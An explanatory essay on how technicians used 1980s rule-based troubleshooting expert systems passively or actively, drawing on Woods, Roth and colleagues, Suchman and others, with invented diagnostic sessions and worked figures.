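# Passive and active use of a troubleshooting expert system by technicians

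## What is a troubleshooting expert system, and what does it ask of a technician?

An expert system is a computer program that solves problems in a narrow field by applying stored knowledge, usually if-then rules that its builders have taken from human specialists. A troubleshooting expert system applies such rules to faulty equipment. The technician answers the program's questions and carries out the tests and measurements it requests, and the program then names a probable fault and a repair. In the early 1980s, engineers built such programs for equipment including locomotives, telephone cables and military electronics.

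Technicians can use a program of this kind passively or actively. Passive use means supplying the data the program requests and carrying out its instructions without judging where the diagnosis is heading. Active use means following the diagnosis with one's own understanding of the equipment, and checking and correcting the program's direction. Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, compared the two among technicians diagnosing electromechanical equipment. They found that active users succeeded where passive users failed once the program's questions and instructions no longer led towards the actual fault.

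### How a rule-based program finds a fault

General Electric's DELTA (Diesel Electric Locomotive Troubleshooting Aid) is a good example because its builders published some of its rules. Piero Bonissone and Harold Johnson, of the company's research centre, described it in the Denver Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Maintenance*, the proceedings of a workshop the US armed services held in October 1983. The prototype had about 530 rules, which represented part of what one senior field service engineer knew. About 330 dealt with faults and repairs. The other 200 ran a help facility that could show the technician drawings, or video of a component and how to replace it.

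The program has two main parts. The knowledge base holds the rules and the facts about the locomotive in the shop. The inference engine, a separate procedure, applies the rules to the facts. Gaines explained in *Designing Expert Systems for Usability* that the builders of an expert system model how an expert performs a task, whereas conventional engineers would model the task itself.

Three of DELTA's rules, put into ordinary English, run as follows:

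- If the engine is idling, and the fuel pressure is below 38 pounds per square inch, and the reading came from the locomotive's own gauge, and that gauge is accurate, then the fuel system has a fault.
- If the technician has attached a test gauge known to be good, and it gives the same reading as the locomotive's gauge, then the locomotive's gauge is accurate.
- When the fuel system has a fault, look for a faulty component within it.

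A session opens with a fixed series of questions about the unit number, the model year and the symptoms the crew reported. A set of higher-level rules then selects the fault areas that could account for those symptoms. The inference engine treats each fault area as a hypothesis and tries to prove or disprove it by working backwards to the evidence. It first checks whether its list of facts already settles the hypothesis. If not, it searches for a rule whose conclusion would settle it, then tries to establish each of that rule's conditions in the same way. The program asks the technician or reads a sensor only when no rule can supply an answer.

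Suppose the hypothesis is a fault in the fuel system. The inference engine finds the first rule above and checks its conditions. If it has no rule for working out whether the locomotive is idling, it asks the technician. It also asks for the fuel pressure and which gauge the technician read. The second rule can establish whether that gauge is accurate, so the program tells the technician to attach a test gauge, waits for confirmation, and asks whether the two readings agree. If the technician answers "yes", the program records that the gauge is accurate and therefore that the fuel system has a fault. The engine also reasons forward from each new fact, carrying out any rule whose conditions now hold. In this case it carries out the third rule, and the program starts asking about the components of the fuel system.

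DELTA could also handle uncertainty. Each rule had a certainty factor, a number from -1 to 1 that measured how strongly the rule's conditions supported its conclusion. DELTA used these factors to combine several pieces of evidence for the same fault. The fuel-pressure conclusion had a factor of 1.00, so DELTA treated it as certain once the conditions held.

The technician sees none of this machinery, only a series of prompts, and answers most of them with a single keystroke: Yes, No, Unknown, Why? or Help. The program's information about the locomotive comes largely from those answers. When the technician confirms that the test gauge is in place, the program records this as a fact, and the rule doesn't check whether the gauge is in the right place. One usability problem Gaines listed is that users of expert systems must answer questions in specialist terms, with no assurance that they understand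 the terms as the builders meant them.

The fuel-pressure rule links a symptom to a fault, but contains nothing about how a fuel system works. In *Artificial Intelligence in Maintenance*, a report for the US Air Force that grew out of the same workshop, Richardson and colleagues (1985) classed DELTA as a "symptom-based" program, which relies on associations that experienced people have learned. They contrasted this with "specification-based" programs, which reason from a description of the equipment's parts, connections and normal behaviour. The symptom-based method was much easier to put into practice, and most of the working industrial systems they listed used it. They also warned that expert systems in general had narrow fields of competence and little ability to check their own conclusions.

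### Why employers wanted such programs

General Electric's problem was the time locomotives spent in the repair shop. A locomotive arrived partly disabled, with a list of symptoms from its crew, and the staff had to find the cause by measuring and testing. Inexperienced staff could spend far too long on this. Bonissone and Johnson wanted DELTA to impose a disciplined procedure that would limit the cost and duration of repairs. *Failure diagnostic expert systems*, a case study built around a 1981 Volkswagen van, similarly argues that few people in repair work generally are skilled at troubleshooting, and that experienced repairers are expensive or unavailable when needed.

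The armed forces had the same difficulty on a larger scale. They already relied on automatic test equipment, with disappointing results. Richardson and colleagues collected figures from earlier studies showing that 15 to 30 per cent of the units technicians removed for repair were in working order, and that this wasted effort took up more than a third of all maintenance hours. Technicians still had to track down as many as half of all persistent faults by hand. The manuals for Navy aircraft were doubling in size about every five years, the number of 17-year-old Americans was due to fall by 24 per cent between 1978 and 1990, and private firms were hiring skilled technicians away. The services had no systematic way to record what senior technicians knew before they left. A program that stored a specialist's rules and led a less experienced person through them seemed to address several of these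 problems.

It also implied a division of labour in which the program held the expertise and the technician needed enough skill to take a reading and replace a part, but perhaps not much more.

### Woods's data gatherer and solution filter

David Woods, then at the Westinghouse research centre in Pittsburgh, examined that division of labour in *Cognitive Technologies* (Woods, 1985), two years before the technician study appeared. He described a hypothetical "computer consultant" whose designers had concentrated on building a machine that usually gave correct answers. Typically, the user starts a session, and the machine controls the data gathering and then offers a solution. The user may ask for an explanation, which usually justifies the machine's answer, and then accepts or overrides the solution.

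Woods drew the arrangement as a diagram with the machine expert at the top, the environment (the equipment or, in medicine, the patient) at the bottom, and the human in between. The human's box has two compartments, "data gatherer" and "solution filter". Data about the environment reach the machine through the first, and the machine's solutions reach the environment through the second. The machine has no other contact with the world. Woods argued that designers of such a system are really working out "how to use the human as an interface between the machine and its environment".

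The designers left measuring and repairing to the user because automating them is difficult and costly. The user also has to filter out bad answers, because the machine is usually but not always right.

The result is machine control of the interaction, in which the program determines the next question, test and action. Woods cited earlier research on people and machines in which this arrangement had strong negative effects on users and on overall performance. He thought that users' reluctance to accept a program's advice was very often a sign that the link between person and machine was badly designed. Designers tended to treat it as a problem of "user acceptance", separate from the quality of the program, and looked for ways to make the program more attractive. Two designers of medical systems had even proposed letting physicians enter the facts they considered important, whether or not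 the program used them.

Filtering is harder than it looks on the diagram because the user has to tell good solutions from bad ones. Woods described this skill with two quantities from signal detection theory, the mathematical study of how observers distinguish signals from noise. Sensitivity is how well the person separates correct solutions from incorrect ones. The response criterion is how much evidence the person needs before accepting or rejecting a solution, given the consequences of each kind of mistake. Woods wrote that very little was known about what makes people good or bad at this. A user could work out a separate solution and compare the two, but then using the machine saves no effort. Woods also warned of a responsibility-authority double bind, in which a person is held responsible for an outcome without effective power over the decisions that produce it.

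He took an example from circuit design. A layout program is built to do the whole job itself, but it leaves five wires unconnected for the engineer to fix. The engineer does not know why the program put anything where it did, and has to think the problem through from the beginning.

The consultant was hypothetical, and Woods left readers to judge how closely real programs resembled it, though he noted that some existing expert systems had come from the same way of thinking. DELTA resembles it closely. Richardson and colleagues observed that DELTA controlled the sequence of diagnostic reasoning and involved the technician only when something needed doing, and they described the human's role in such systems as that of a "sensor and manipulator". The Why? and Help keys make this role a little less limited. But the help that Bonissone and Johnson described was mostly with carrying out a step,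 such as finding the plug where the test gauge goes, and they mentioned no command for proposing a different line of inquiry.

### Two measures of success

Woods's objection to the consultant depends on treating the person and the program together as the system. A program judged alone succeeds if its solutions are usually correct, but it may still be part of a poor system. Woods and his colleague Erik Hollnagel had introduced this broader view in 1983, using the term "joint cognitive system" for a person and machine whose performance is judged as a unit. The standard for such a system is more demanding, since the pair should do better than either the person or the machine could alone.

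An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose a program finds the right fault in 80 cases out of 100, and a technician working alone would find it in 60. By the first measure the program is a success, whoever uses it. But suppose the technician filters its answers. A careful filterer catches 15 of the 20 wrong answers, mistakenly rejects 5 of the 80 right ones, and then solves half of the 20 rejected cases unaided. The pair gets 85 right, which is better than either alone. A poor filterer using the same program catches only 4 of the wrong answers, rejects 20 of the right ones, and solves half of the 24 rejected cases. That pair gets 72 right, fewer than the 80 the technician would have got by accepting every answer. Woods expected joint performance with the hypothetical consultant to be no better than the machine's alone, and possibly worse. He based this on argument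 and on a few models and studies by others, and did not test it on a working expert system.

### Prosthesis and instrument

Woods based his proposal for what designers should build instead on two meanings of the word "consultant". A consultant can be someone who takes over a problem that is beyond the skill of the person who had it, or a source of information for a person who stays in charge of solving the problem. The words "prosthesis" and "instrument" describe these two roles, although Woods did not use them in the 1985 article. A prosthesis replaces an ability the user supposedly lacks, in this case the ability to reason about the fault. An instrument is something the user reasons with, as a technician reasons with a pressure gauge.

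Woods found support for the instrument in studies of people advising people. James Alty and Michael Coombs examined how specialists at a university helped computer users. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the advisor took control, asked for specific information, thought it over and announced a solution with little explanation of how they had reached it. This usually solved some problem, but often only the immediate form of the user's real problem. In the better sessions, the two people shared control and worked out together what the problem was. This evidence suggests that good advice includes answers to questions such as what would happen if the user tried a certain step, what side effects it might have and what has to be in place beforehand. These were conversations between humans about computing, so they bear on machine diagnosis only by analogy, but the unsatisfactory sessions clearly resemble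 the hypothetical consultant.

*Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) includes a diagram of the expert system as an instrument. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, placed the human operator in direct contact with the process under control and the expert system to one side as a decision aid. The operator sends it questions and receives answers or advice, much as an executive consults a research staff. The aid has its own access to some of the measurements, so the operator is not its only source of data. In Woods's diagram of the consultant, by contrast, the human supplies the data that the machine requests.

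In a locomotive shop, an instrument would let the technician ask what else could cause low fuel pressure, or what a particular test would rule out, before deciding what to do next. Richardson and colleagues sketched such a design, called a mixed-initiative system, in which the person and the program both take part in the diagnostic reasoning. They recommended basic research on it and noted that little or no applied work in artificial intelligence was addressing the problem, so a technician in the mid-1980s was unlikely to come across such a system.

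## What did the 1987 study observe?

Roth and colleagues found a contrast between passive and active users among technicians working with an actual expert system, whereas Woods's computer consultant was hypothetical.

*Behind Human Error*, a 1994 book Woods wrote with other colleagues, cites the study as evidence about expert systems that, like the consultant, control how the problem is solved and leave the user to supply the data.

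According to the book, the results showed that this arrangement was "very brittle in the face of complicating factors". A brittle program or procedure tends to fail abruptly in conditions its designers did not foresee. The book says that a person and program must be able to cope together with new situations, special conditions, mistakes in carrying out the instructions, and bugs in the program itself. So one wrong answer from the technician may be enough to send a program off track, even when its rules are sound.

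The book reports this result without session counts or success rates. Its summary supports the claim that the arrangement failed when complications arose, but does not show how often this happened or how large the gap was between passive and active users.

### Passive and active use in a session

An invented session with DELTA, the locomotive program, shows how the two kinds of use can differ. Suppose the fuel system is working properly at 43 pounds per square inch, but the locomotive's faulty gauge shows 33. The program tells the technician to attach a test gauge and asks whether the two readings agree. The technician misreads the test gauge as 33 and answers "yes". The program records that the locomotive's gauge is accurate, concludes with complete certainty that the fuel system has a fault, and starts asking about the system's components.

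A passive technician keeps checking each component the program mentions and reporting what they find, but doesn't ask whether the fuel system was the right place to look. Even if every answer after the first mistake is correct, the session can end with no fault found or a good part replaced.

An active technician may do the same for the first few steps. But as they find that one component after another works, they start to doubt the reading that led the program to the fuel system. They go back to the two gauges, see that the readings differ, and start a new session with the correct answer.

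A passive technician and an active one press the same keys and take the same measurements until something goes wrong. It is therefore hard to tell them apart in a session that runs as the designers expected, and a passive user can do well in such a session. "Passive" and "active" describe what someone does during a session, so the same technician could be passive in one session and active in another, or change partway through.

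### Noticing a problem and recovering from it

An active user has to decide when to stop trusting the program. *Behind Human Error* cites the 1987 study when it discusses this decision, and gives the example of the pulse oximeter, which measures the oxygen in a patient's blood and can be unreliable when blood flow is poor. An anaesthetist who sees a reading of 80 per cent has to work out whether the patient is short of oxygen or the device is wrong. A technician with a doubtful pressure reading has much the same problem.

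According to the book, a person may correctly doubt the machine's solution and still fail to solve the problem on their own.

In work that Woods and other colleagues published in 1987, nuclear power plant operators used paper instructions to respond to real and simulated accidents. Their problems fell into two categories. Some operators kept following the instructions by rote after circumstances had changed and the instructions no longer fitted. Others used the instructions actively and correctly saw that the standard response was inadequate, but adapted it badly, for example by missing a side effect.

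These operators were following paper procedures, so the finding does not show how often technicians using an expert system would fail in each way. It does suggest that the successful technicians in Roth and colleagues' study had to notice that the program was off track and know enough about the equipment to bring the diagnosis back to the actual fault.

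## Why did following the instructions fail when the program went off track?

A rule-based program draws conclusions from its list of facts, and a technician who follows it by rote does not question that list. If one of the facts is misleading, the program can apply sound rules, reach a wrong conclusion and base its later requests on it. The technician may then carry out every request correctly without getting closer to the fault.

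### How one misleading fact sends a program off track

Suppose a technician using the program has to measure the output of a 24-volt power supply. The equipment may be in a state the program's builders did not foresee, in which a working supply gives no output. The technician may misread the instruction and measure at the wrong terminals. Or the program may contain a mistake, such as a rule copied from an older model with a 48-volt supply, so that a normal 24 volts counts as too low. In each case the program wrongly diagnoses a faulty supply.

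The inference engine then treats this conclusion as a new fact and looks for rules that use it. It does not recheck the original reading unless the builders wrote a rule to do so. DELTA's builders wrote one for the locomotive's fuel gauge, but a rule like this covers only the failure its builders anticipated, and it relies on another answer from the technician.

Once the program goes off track, its requests concern the wrong part of the equipment. Truthful answers may not correct the error, because the program interprets them based on its first mistake.

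In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook distinguish brittle strategies from poor ones, which break down very easily, and from robust ones, which work in a wide range of circumstances but still cannot guarantee success. Following a good program by rote is brittle rather than poor. It can succeed for months, which makes the eventual failure hard to understand. *Behind Human Error* also describes following any instructions by rote as brittle, whether they are on paper or on a screen, and however elaborate they are.

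### An invented session

In the following invented session, a small conveyor in a mailroom will not start because a connector between its relay and its motor has come loose. Mains power passes through a safety switch to a power supply, which converts it to 24 volts. The supply feeds the motor through the relay, and also a lamp on the front of the machine. Opening the rear panel trips the safety switch and cuts the power. A technician who needs to take measurements can restore it by pulling the switch out to a service position. The specialist whose rules the program uses always did this but never thought to mention it.

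The program asks whether the conveyor is plugged in and whether the fuse is intact. The technician answers "yes" to both. It then tells the technician to open the rear panel and measure the supply's output. The meter reads zero, and the technician enters that reading. Under one of the program's rules, the supply is faulty if the conveyor is plugged in, the fuse is intact and the output is below 22 volts, so the program tells the technician to replace the supply.

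The meter works and its probes are in the right place, so the reading is accurate. But the supply's power was cut off during the reading, and the specialist's rule was meant for a supply with its power on.

A passive technician fits a new supply, closes the panel, presses the start button and reports that the conveyor does not move. The program asks for the output again, so the technician opens the panel, which trips the switch, and reads zero again. The program has a rule that if a new supply has no output, something connected to it may be causing a short circuit. It tells the technician to disconnect the relay, the lamp and the control board one at a time, and to measure the output after each. Every reading is zero. The program runs out of rules and recommends sending the conveyor to the workshop. The technician has replaced a good part and never looked at the connector. The lamp had come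 on whenever it was connected and the panel was closed, but the program did not ask about it.

An active technician also opens the panel and reads zero, but remembers that the lamp was lit when they arrived. The lamp and the motor share a supply, so the supply was working a minute ago, and only the panel has changed since then. The technician finds the safety switch and pulls it out to the service position. The lamp comes on and the meter reads 24 volts.

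The technician then starts a new session and enters the correct reading. The program rules out the supply and asks for the voltage on the motor's side of the relay while the start button is pressed, which is 24. It then asks for the voltage at the motor, which is zero, and concludes that there is a break between the relay and the motor. The technician finds the loose connector there. The program and its rules were the same in both sessions. The active technician only had to notice that one of the program's facts was misleading and correct it, which did not require being better than the program at finding faults.

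### Why the second zero matters more than the first

Replacing the supply after the first reading was not foolish. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10 in every 100 conveyors that reach this test have a faulty supply, and that technicians forget the safety switch in 5 sessions out of 100, whatever the fault. A zero reading then occurs in 14.5 sessions out of 100: the 5 with the power off, plus the 9.5 of the other 95 in which the supply is faulty. The supply is faulty in 10 of those 14.5 sessions, or 69 per cent.

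Leaving short circuits aside, the second zero raises the chance that the power is off to 99 per cent. If 1 new supply in 200 is dead out of the box, two zeros in a row occur about 5 times in 100 because the power is off, and only about 0.05 times in 100 because both supplies are bad. The later tests, with everything disconnected, make a short circuit unlikely as well. Neither a program that has already recorded the first conclusion as certain nor a passive technician makes this calculation.

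Woods and Cook describe a similar pattern in people working without such a program. They call it "fixation" when someone keeps to an assessment despite opportunities to revise it. The first assessment usually fits the partial information available at the time. The person fails later, by overlooking or explaining away evidence that does not fit. According to Woods and Cook, breaking a fixation usually takes someone with a fresh point of view.

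In the invented session, the expert system could not offer a fresh point of view because its facts about the conveyor came from the technician. The two shared the same misleading reading, and each relied on the other to make sense of it. Woods raised this problem in his 1985 article, noting that people fixate partly because they stop considering alternatives too early. He asked whether a machine that offered its own solution would widen or narrow the search, but left the question open. The program narrowed the passive technician's search to the power supply and whatever was connected to it.

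### What the active technician knew

The active technician used a mental model, an understanding of the equipment that lets a person predict what it will do. Smith and Collins (1983), in *Applied Cognitive Science*, reviewed research on such models, including de Kleer and Brown's work on how people reason about devices such as a door buzzer. On their account, a person needs to know how the components are connected and how each one's output changes with its input. They can then work out in their head what the device will do, even if a component fails.

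De Kleer and Brown added the condition that the description of each component should not include assumptions about how the whole device is meant to work. Otherwise the model is useful only while the device is intact. In the conveyor's case, "The supply gives 24 volts" assumes that mains power is reaching the supply. Adding "when mains power reaches it" removes that assumption and prompts the technician to ask whether the power is reaching it. The program's rule treated the power as present once the plug and the fuse had passed their checks, which is safe with the panel closed but not with it open.

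The passive technician may have known all this too. Woods and Cook use the term "inert knowledge" for things a person can recall in one setting, such as an exam, but doesn't think of in another where they are needed. Someone could explain what a safety switch does and still not think of it while typing a zero into a program that requests only a number.

### Why more exact instructions do not solve the problem

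According to *Behind Human Error*, more careful and explicit wording can remove some problems of this kind. In the invented example, telling the technician to pull out the safety switch before measuring would prevent the failure. But it would not help with other conditions the builders had not thought of. The meter might be on the wrong range, or a colleague might have switched off the power at the wall since the technician answered the first question.

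The book points out that adding clauses for exceptional cases also makes instructions harder to understand and carry out in ordinary ones, and that organisations rarely have the resources to find and close every gap. It mentions an aviation incident in which the crew used about 26 procedures. If each had covered every exception, the crew would have had far more to read during the emergency.

One nuclear power plant tried something close to this remedy. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the American regulator encouraged utilities to write detailed, comprehensive work procedures, and managers at this plant required staff to follow them to the letter. According to *Behind Human Error*, which summarises a study by Hirschhorn (1993), the procedures were still incomplete and sometimes contradictory. In some situations that the procedures did not cover, staff could not do the job adequately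 if they followed them strictly.

Even with a complete set of procedures, the user must decide how to combine them. Woods and Cook describe an experiment by Fischer, Orasanu and Montvalo (1993) in which airline crews in a simulated flight dealt with several connected problems, each with its own written procedure. The more effective crews kept track of how the problems affected one another, while the less effective crews tended to make one problem worse while solving another.

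*Behind Human Error* traces the difficulty to language. Speakers leave a great deal unsaid, and listeners fill the gaps with what they know about the world and the speaker's purpose. For example, someone told to "measure the supply's output" who knows that the purpose is to find out whether the supply works will make sure it has power, because the measurement is pointless otherwise. Someone who thinks the request is only for a number has no reason to check.

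#### Assembling a circuit with and without explanations

Smith and Goodman (1984) tested whether such knowledge helps people carry out instructions. They asked people to assemble a simple electrical circuit with a battery, an on-off switch and a bulb. One group received only the steps, in order. Other groups received the same steps plus explanations of either the circuit's structure, including its main components and their parts, or its function, such as how electricity flows through conductors.

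Smith and Collins reported that people read a step faster and carried it out more accurately when an explanation came before it. Explanations also improved people's memory for the steps and their ability to troubleshoot a faulty version of the circuit. The troubleshooting result is the most relevant here, because a list of assembly steps does not cover what to do when the circuit does not work.

Both kinds of explanation helped, although Smith and Collins thought that perhaps only the functional kind gave people a true model of the circuit. So people may benefit from knowing what a step contributes to the whole, even if they don't fully understand how the device works. The experiment suggests that people following instructions need more than the steps. But it used a small circuit and correct instructions, so it doesn't show how much an explanation would help a technician whose program had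 gone off track.

#### Suchman's study of a photocopier

A computer could, in principle, fill the gaps during a session by explaining itself and responding to what the user does. Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, studied a large photocopier whose designers intended it to do this. Its "expert help system" was a computer-based adviser on how to use the copier. The design was based on the assumptions that people act by carrying out plans and that communication succeeds when each side recognises the other's plan.

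Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied how users interacted with the machine through conversation analysis, the close study of how people reach and repair a shared understanding as they talk. She concluded that the machine's insensitivity to particular circumstances was both a central resource for its designers and a fundamental limitation. The conveyor program shows both. Its builders could write one set of requests for every conveyor because the program did not need to take account of the room, the lamp or the open panel. For the same reason, it could not detect when a request did not suit the situation.

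A specialist standing beside the technician would probably have seen the dark lamp and asked about the safety switch. Suchman argued that people understand one another by noticing and repairing misunderstandings, using what both can see of the situation. She also argued that plans are necessarily vague because they must leave room for circumstances nobody can foresee, so the person acting has to work out the details.

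She used a case study of a single machine to examine the assumptions behind its design. The study helps explain how a program's instructions can stop matching what its user is doing, but she did not estimate how often this happens.

### Noticing the problem is not enough

The nuclear plant operators had trouble both when they followed their written instructions for too long and when they rightly departed from them. So although rote following is brittle, departing from the program whenever technicians have doubts may not solve the problem.

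One type of nuclear reactor accident shows how operators can end up following instructions that do not fit the situation. In some reactors, hot water from the reactor passes through tubes in a steam generator and heats a separate body of water. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the other side, where radiation monitors give an almost certain sign of the break. *Behind Human Error* describes a version in which a loss of electric power just before the break stops the flow of water or air to the monitors. They then show no radiation despite the leak, so their reading, like the zero on the technician's meter, does not have its usual meaning.

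The remaining signs, low pressure and a low water level, fit several kinds of break, and the strongest candidate is not a broken tube. The sign that points to a broken tube, an unusually high water level in one steam generator, takes time to appear. The book reports that diagnosis took much longer when the radiation signal was missing, both in real accidents and in simulations with experienced crews. A crew that had started the procedure for the wrong kind of break would keep treating the wrong accident unless it noticed the rising level and switched procedures.

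In the invented conveyor example, a third technician has good reason to depart from the instructions but does so unsafely. They also work out that the open panel has cut the power, but do not know about the service position. They connect a wire across the safety switch, read 24 volts, restart the program and find the loose connector. The conveyor runs, so they close the panel and leave with the wire still in place. The diagnosis was correct, but because the wire bypasses the switch, the next person to open the panel will be working beside live parts and a moving belt.

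The technician was right to distrust the reading but dealt with it the wrong way. Woods and Cook report that missing a side effect is a very common failure in systems with closely connected parts, where a single action has several effects. To recover safely, the technician needed to know what the switch was for as well as how it had affected the reading.

Experience does not remove this risk. *How Experts and Nonexperts Operate Electronic Equipment from Instructions* (Kieras, Tibbits and Bovair, 1984) reports an experiment in which electronics experts who could choose which instructions to read did worse on one complex and unfamiliar device than experts who had to read every step. They often made mistakes because they skipped instructions. One expert plugged an indicator light into the wrong socket and then spent a long time adjusting the controls, trying to make it light up.

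## Did active use bring success, or did expertise?

Roth and colleagues observed some technicians using the program actively and others passively, but nobody had assigned them to either role. The technicians who redirected the program may simply have known the equipment better. If so, telling a less knowledgeable colleague to question the program more would achieve little. The active technician in the conveyor example both questioned the diagnosis and understood the wiring.

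### Three explanations of the same contrast

The first possible explanation is that engaging with the diagnosis causes success. If so, technicians who check the diagnosis should do better than equally knowledgeable ones who do not, and instructions to check should help nearly everyone.

Alternatively, expertise may cause both active use and success. Experts question the program because they can see its mistakes, and they find faults because they know the equipment. An expert who answers every prompt without comment might still spot a loose connector while taking a meter reading. If expertise explains both, technicians with equal knowledge should do equally well, however much they question the program.

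Expertise may also help only when the person is engaged. In that case, a knowledgeable technician who follows the program by rote would fail as a novice would, because they wouldn't use what they know. An engaged novice would have doubts about the program but wouldn't know how to act on them.

The invented figures below show how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. They cover 50 sessions in which the program goes off track, 25 with experts and 25 with novices. Experts are active in 20 of their sessions and novices in 5 of theirs. The table gives the number of sessions in which the technician finds the fault.

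| Explanation | Active experts | Passive experts | Active novices | Passive novices | All active | All passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement causes success | 16 of 20 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 20 | 20 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Expertise causes both | 16 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 20 | 17 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Expertise works only with engagement | 16 of 20 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 20 | 17 of 25 | 5 of 25 |

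Active technicians succeed much more often than passive ones in every row. Even if engagement contributes nothing, they succeed in 68 per cent of sessions, against 32 per cent for passive technicians. The rows differ only for passive experts and active novices, and both groups will be small if experts tend to be active.

The contrast that Roth and colleagues found fits all three explanations. A detailed record of a session could narrow them down a little. If a technician repeats a measurement, gets a different reading and then finds the fault, the check helped in that session. But the record cannot show whether a less knowledgeable colleague who was told to check would have repeated the same measurement.

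"Expertise" may also cover two kinds of knowledge, one of the equipment and one of the program. Woods asked in 1985 whether users could detect a program's errors because an answer looked odd for that type of problem, or because they had learned that the program usually went wrong in that situation. Someone could learn where the program tends to fail through months of use without knowing the equipment especially well. A study that matched technicians only on their knowledge of the equipment would not control for their knowledge of the program.

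### Judging the technicians after the event

A researcher who knows how a session ended may also find it hard to judge how the technician behaved. Woods and Cook call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by its result. In one study they cite, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked anaesthetists to rate the care in a set of cases. The anaesthetists rated the same care as substandard when the outcome was bad and acceptable when it was neutral.

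Knowing the outcome also affects what people think others could have foreseen. Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist, told some participants how a historical event had turned out and asked them to estimate the chances of several outcomes as if they did not know. They still rated the actual outcome as more likely than people who had not been told did. Later experiments found the same effect even when researchers warned participants about it.

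Knowing how a session ended can change how an observer interprets a technician's behavior. A minute's pause before answering a prompt can look like careful thought if the technician went on to make the right repair, but like confusion if the technician failed. If Roth and colleagues knew the outcomes when they classified the technicians as active or passive, this bias could account for part of the link between active use and success.

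The definition of active use adds to the problem because it includes correcting the program's direction, and a technician who has done that successfully is already close to finding the fault. A technician who rightly doubted the program, tested the wrong component and gave up was also active, but an observer could easily record them as lost.

Judges could classify each technician as active or passive using only the part of the session before the program went off track, without knowing how the session ended. They could count specific actions, such as repeating a measurement or making a test the program had not requested. This would reduce bias in the classification, but the active technicians might still be the more expert ones.

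### An experiment with assigned roles

A researcher can control for expertise more directly by assigning people to the active and passive roles and giving them a task on which nobody is an expert. Idaszak and Hulin (1989), in *Active Participation in Highly Automated Systems*, did this with 112 male undergraduates, who worked in pairs on a simulated process system.

Each student monitored half of the system, which consisted of 12 or 13 linked components whose values changed over time. A component first reached a "limit", an early sign that it needed adjusting. If the student did not adjust it, its value left the normal range and an alarm appeared. The system did not represent real equipment, so prior knowledge gave nobody an advantage. A film played throughout to give bored students something else to watch.

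The two groups received different instructions:

- **Active students** learned to use the rules that governed the components. One rule was that when two components fed a third, each had to have a lower value than the third. The researchers told these students to watch closely and make adjustments before an alarm appeared.
- **Passive students** learned mainly how to respond to signals. The researchers told them that the computer would apply the rules and set off the alarms, so they did not need to watch the screen all the time.

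The researchers also varied whether partners talked to each other, both during monitoring and during a later diagnostic task.

Active students took an average of 6.7 seconds to detect a limit and 3.1 seconds to detect an alarm, while passive students took 8.8 and 4.8 seconds. Both differences were statistically significant. In a quiz about the film, active students scored 11.9 points out of 42 and passive students scored 24.6, so the passive students evidently spent more time watching it.

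These results show that instructions can change how quickly people notice a problem, even when nobody starts with more expertise. But one group was told to watch closely and the other that it could look away, so a difference in detection times is not surprising. The alarm result is a little more informative because both groups were supposed to respond to alarms.

#### Finding the cause of a failure

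The diagnostic task was closer to a technician's work. Eight minutes into a second period of monitoring, some components stopped responding to adjustment. Students then received a diagram of the whole 25-component network and information about the state of four components. They had up to 20 minutes to find the component that had made the others fail, working backwards through the network and testing connections.

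Jens Rasmussen, an engineer who studied how operators control complex systems, distinguished rule-based behaviour, in which a person applies a familiar procedure, from knowledge-based behaviour, in which a person reasons from an understanding of the system. Idaszak and Hulin based their hypotheses on this distinction. They expected students who had reasoned about the system while it was running normally to be better at diagnosing a failure.

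The researchers concluded that active participation improved diagnosis, but their detailed results support this only weakly. They report no overall advantage for active students in accuracy or speed. The effect depended on whether partners talked. Among pairs who talked while diagnosing, active students gave the most plausible answers and passive students the least plausible.

This pattern had a p-value of 0.08. If there were no real effect, chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about 8 times in 100, and researchers usually require fewer than 5. The pattern is also based on far fewer observations than the monitoring results. The active students who talked took the longest to reach an answer, so they may have gained plausibility by working more slowly.

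#### How well the experiment separated engagement from knowledge

The experiment did not completely separate active use from expertise. All the students had a few minutes to learn the rules, but the active group received more instruction in how to use them. Any advantage that group had could therefore have come partly from knowing more about the system.

Idaszak and Hulin tested what the students knew by asking them to draw their half of the system from memory. The drawings were similar. Active students remembered about one more component value on average, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. Better knowledge of the layout is therefore unlikely to explain the active students' faster monitoring.

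Idaszak and Hulin suggested that a drawing was the wrong test of the knowledge that monitoring requires. They cited J. A. Landeweerd (1979), who had found that a visual picture of a process was relevant to diagnosing faults, while knowledge of cause and effect was more relevant to controlling the process. If so, the similar drawings may help explain why the active students were not clearly better at diagnosis.

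The results fit the earlier distinction between noticing a problem and recovering from it. Engagement made the students notice problems faster, but there is little evidence that it made them better at finding the cause. Since none of the students was an expert, the experiment cannot show whether engagement would have helped experts more, as the third explanation predicts. The students also had no adviser that could give them wrong instructions. Idaszak and Hulin warned that an hour or so with an artificial system might not represent work with real ones.

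### Experts with difficulties and novices with programs

Even experts have trouble finding faults, which suggests that expertise alone is not enough. Bereiter and Miller (1990), in *Difficulties in Troubleshooting Automated Manufacturing Systems*, found that expert maintenance staff in computer-controlled manufacturing had difficulty collecting background information, testing hypotheses, attempting repairs and forming beliefs about what had caused a failure.

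Bereiter and Miller recommended changes to plant management and control system design, which suggests that the experts' difficulties came partly from their working conditions. These difficulties are evidence against the idea that expertise guarantees success, but they do not show whether more engagement would have helped.

At the other extreme, the user has little technical knowledge and the program is supposed to supply it. In *Expert systems in (inter)action*, Whalen and Vinkhuyzen (2000) studied expert systems used to diagnose problems with document machines over the telephone. They criticised designers who wanted to put most or all of the necessary knowledge into the program and leave the user to enter data and retrieve information. In their view, these designers concentrated on dividing tasks between person and machine and neglected fundamental differences between how people act and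 how machines operate.

Telephone diagnosis shows why data entry may take more knowledge than such designers assume. The caller may not know the program's terms, so the staff member at the keyboard has to choose among them without seeing the machine. Suppose a caller says their copies are "coming out dirty", and the program offers "lines", "specks" and "grey background", each of which leads to a different part of the machine. A staff member who does not know that the difference matters may pick whichever sounds closest and direct the program to the wrong part of the machine with the first answer.

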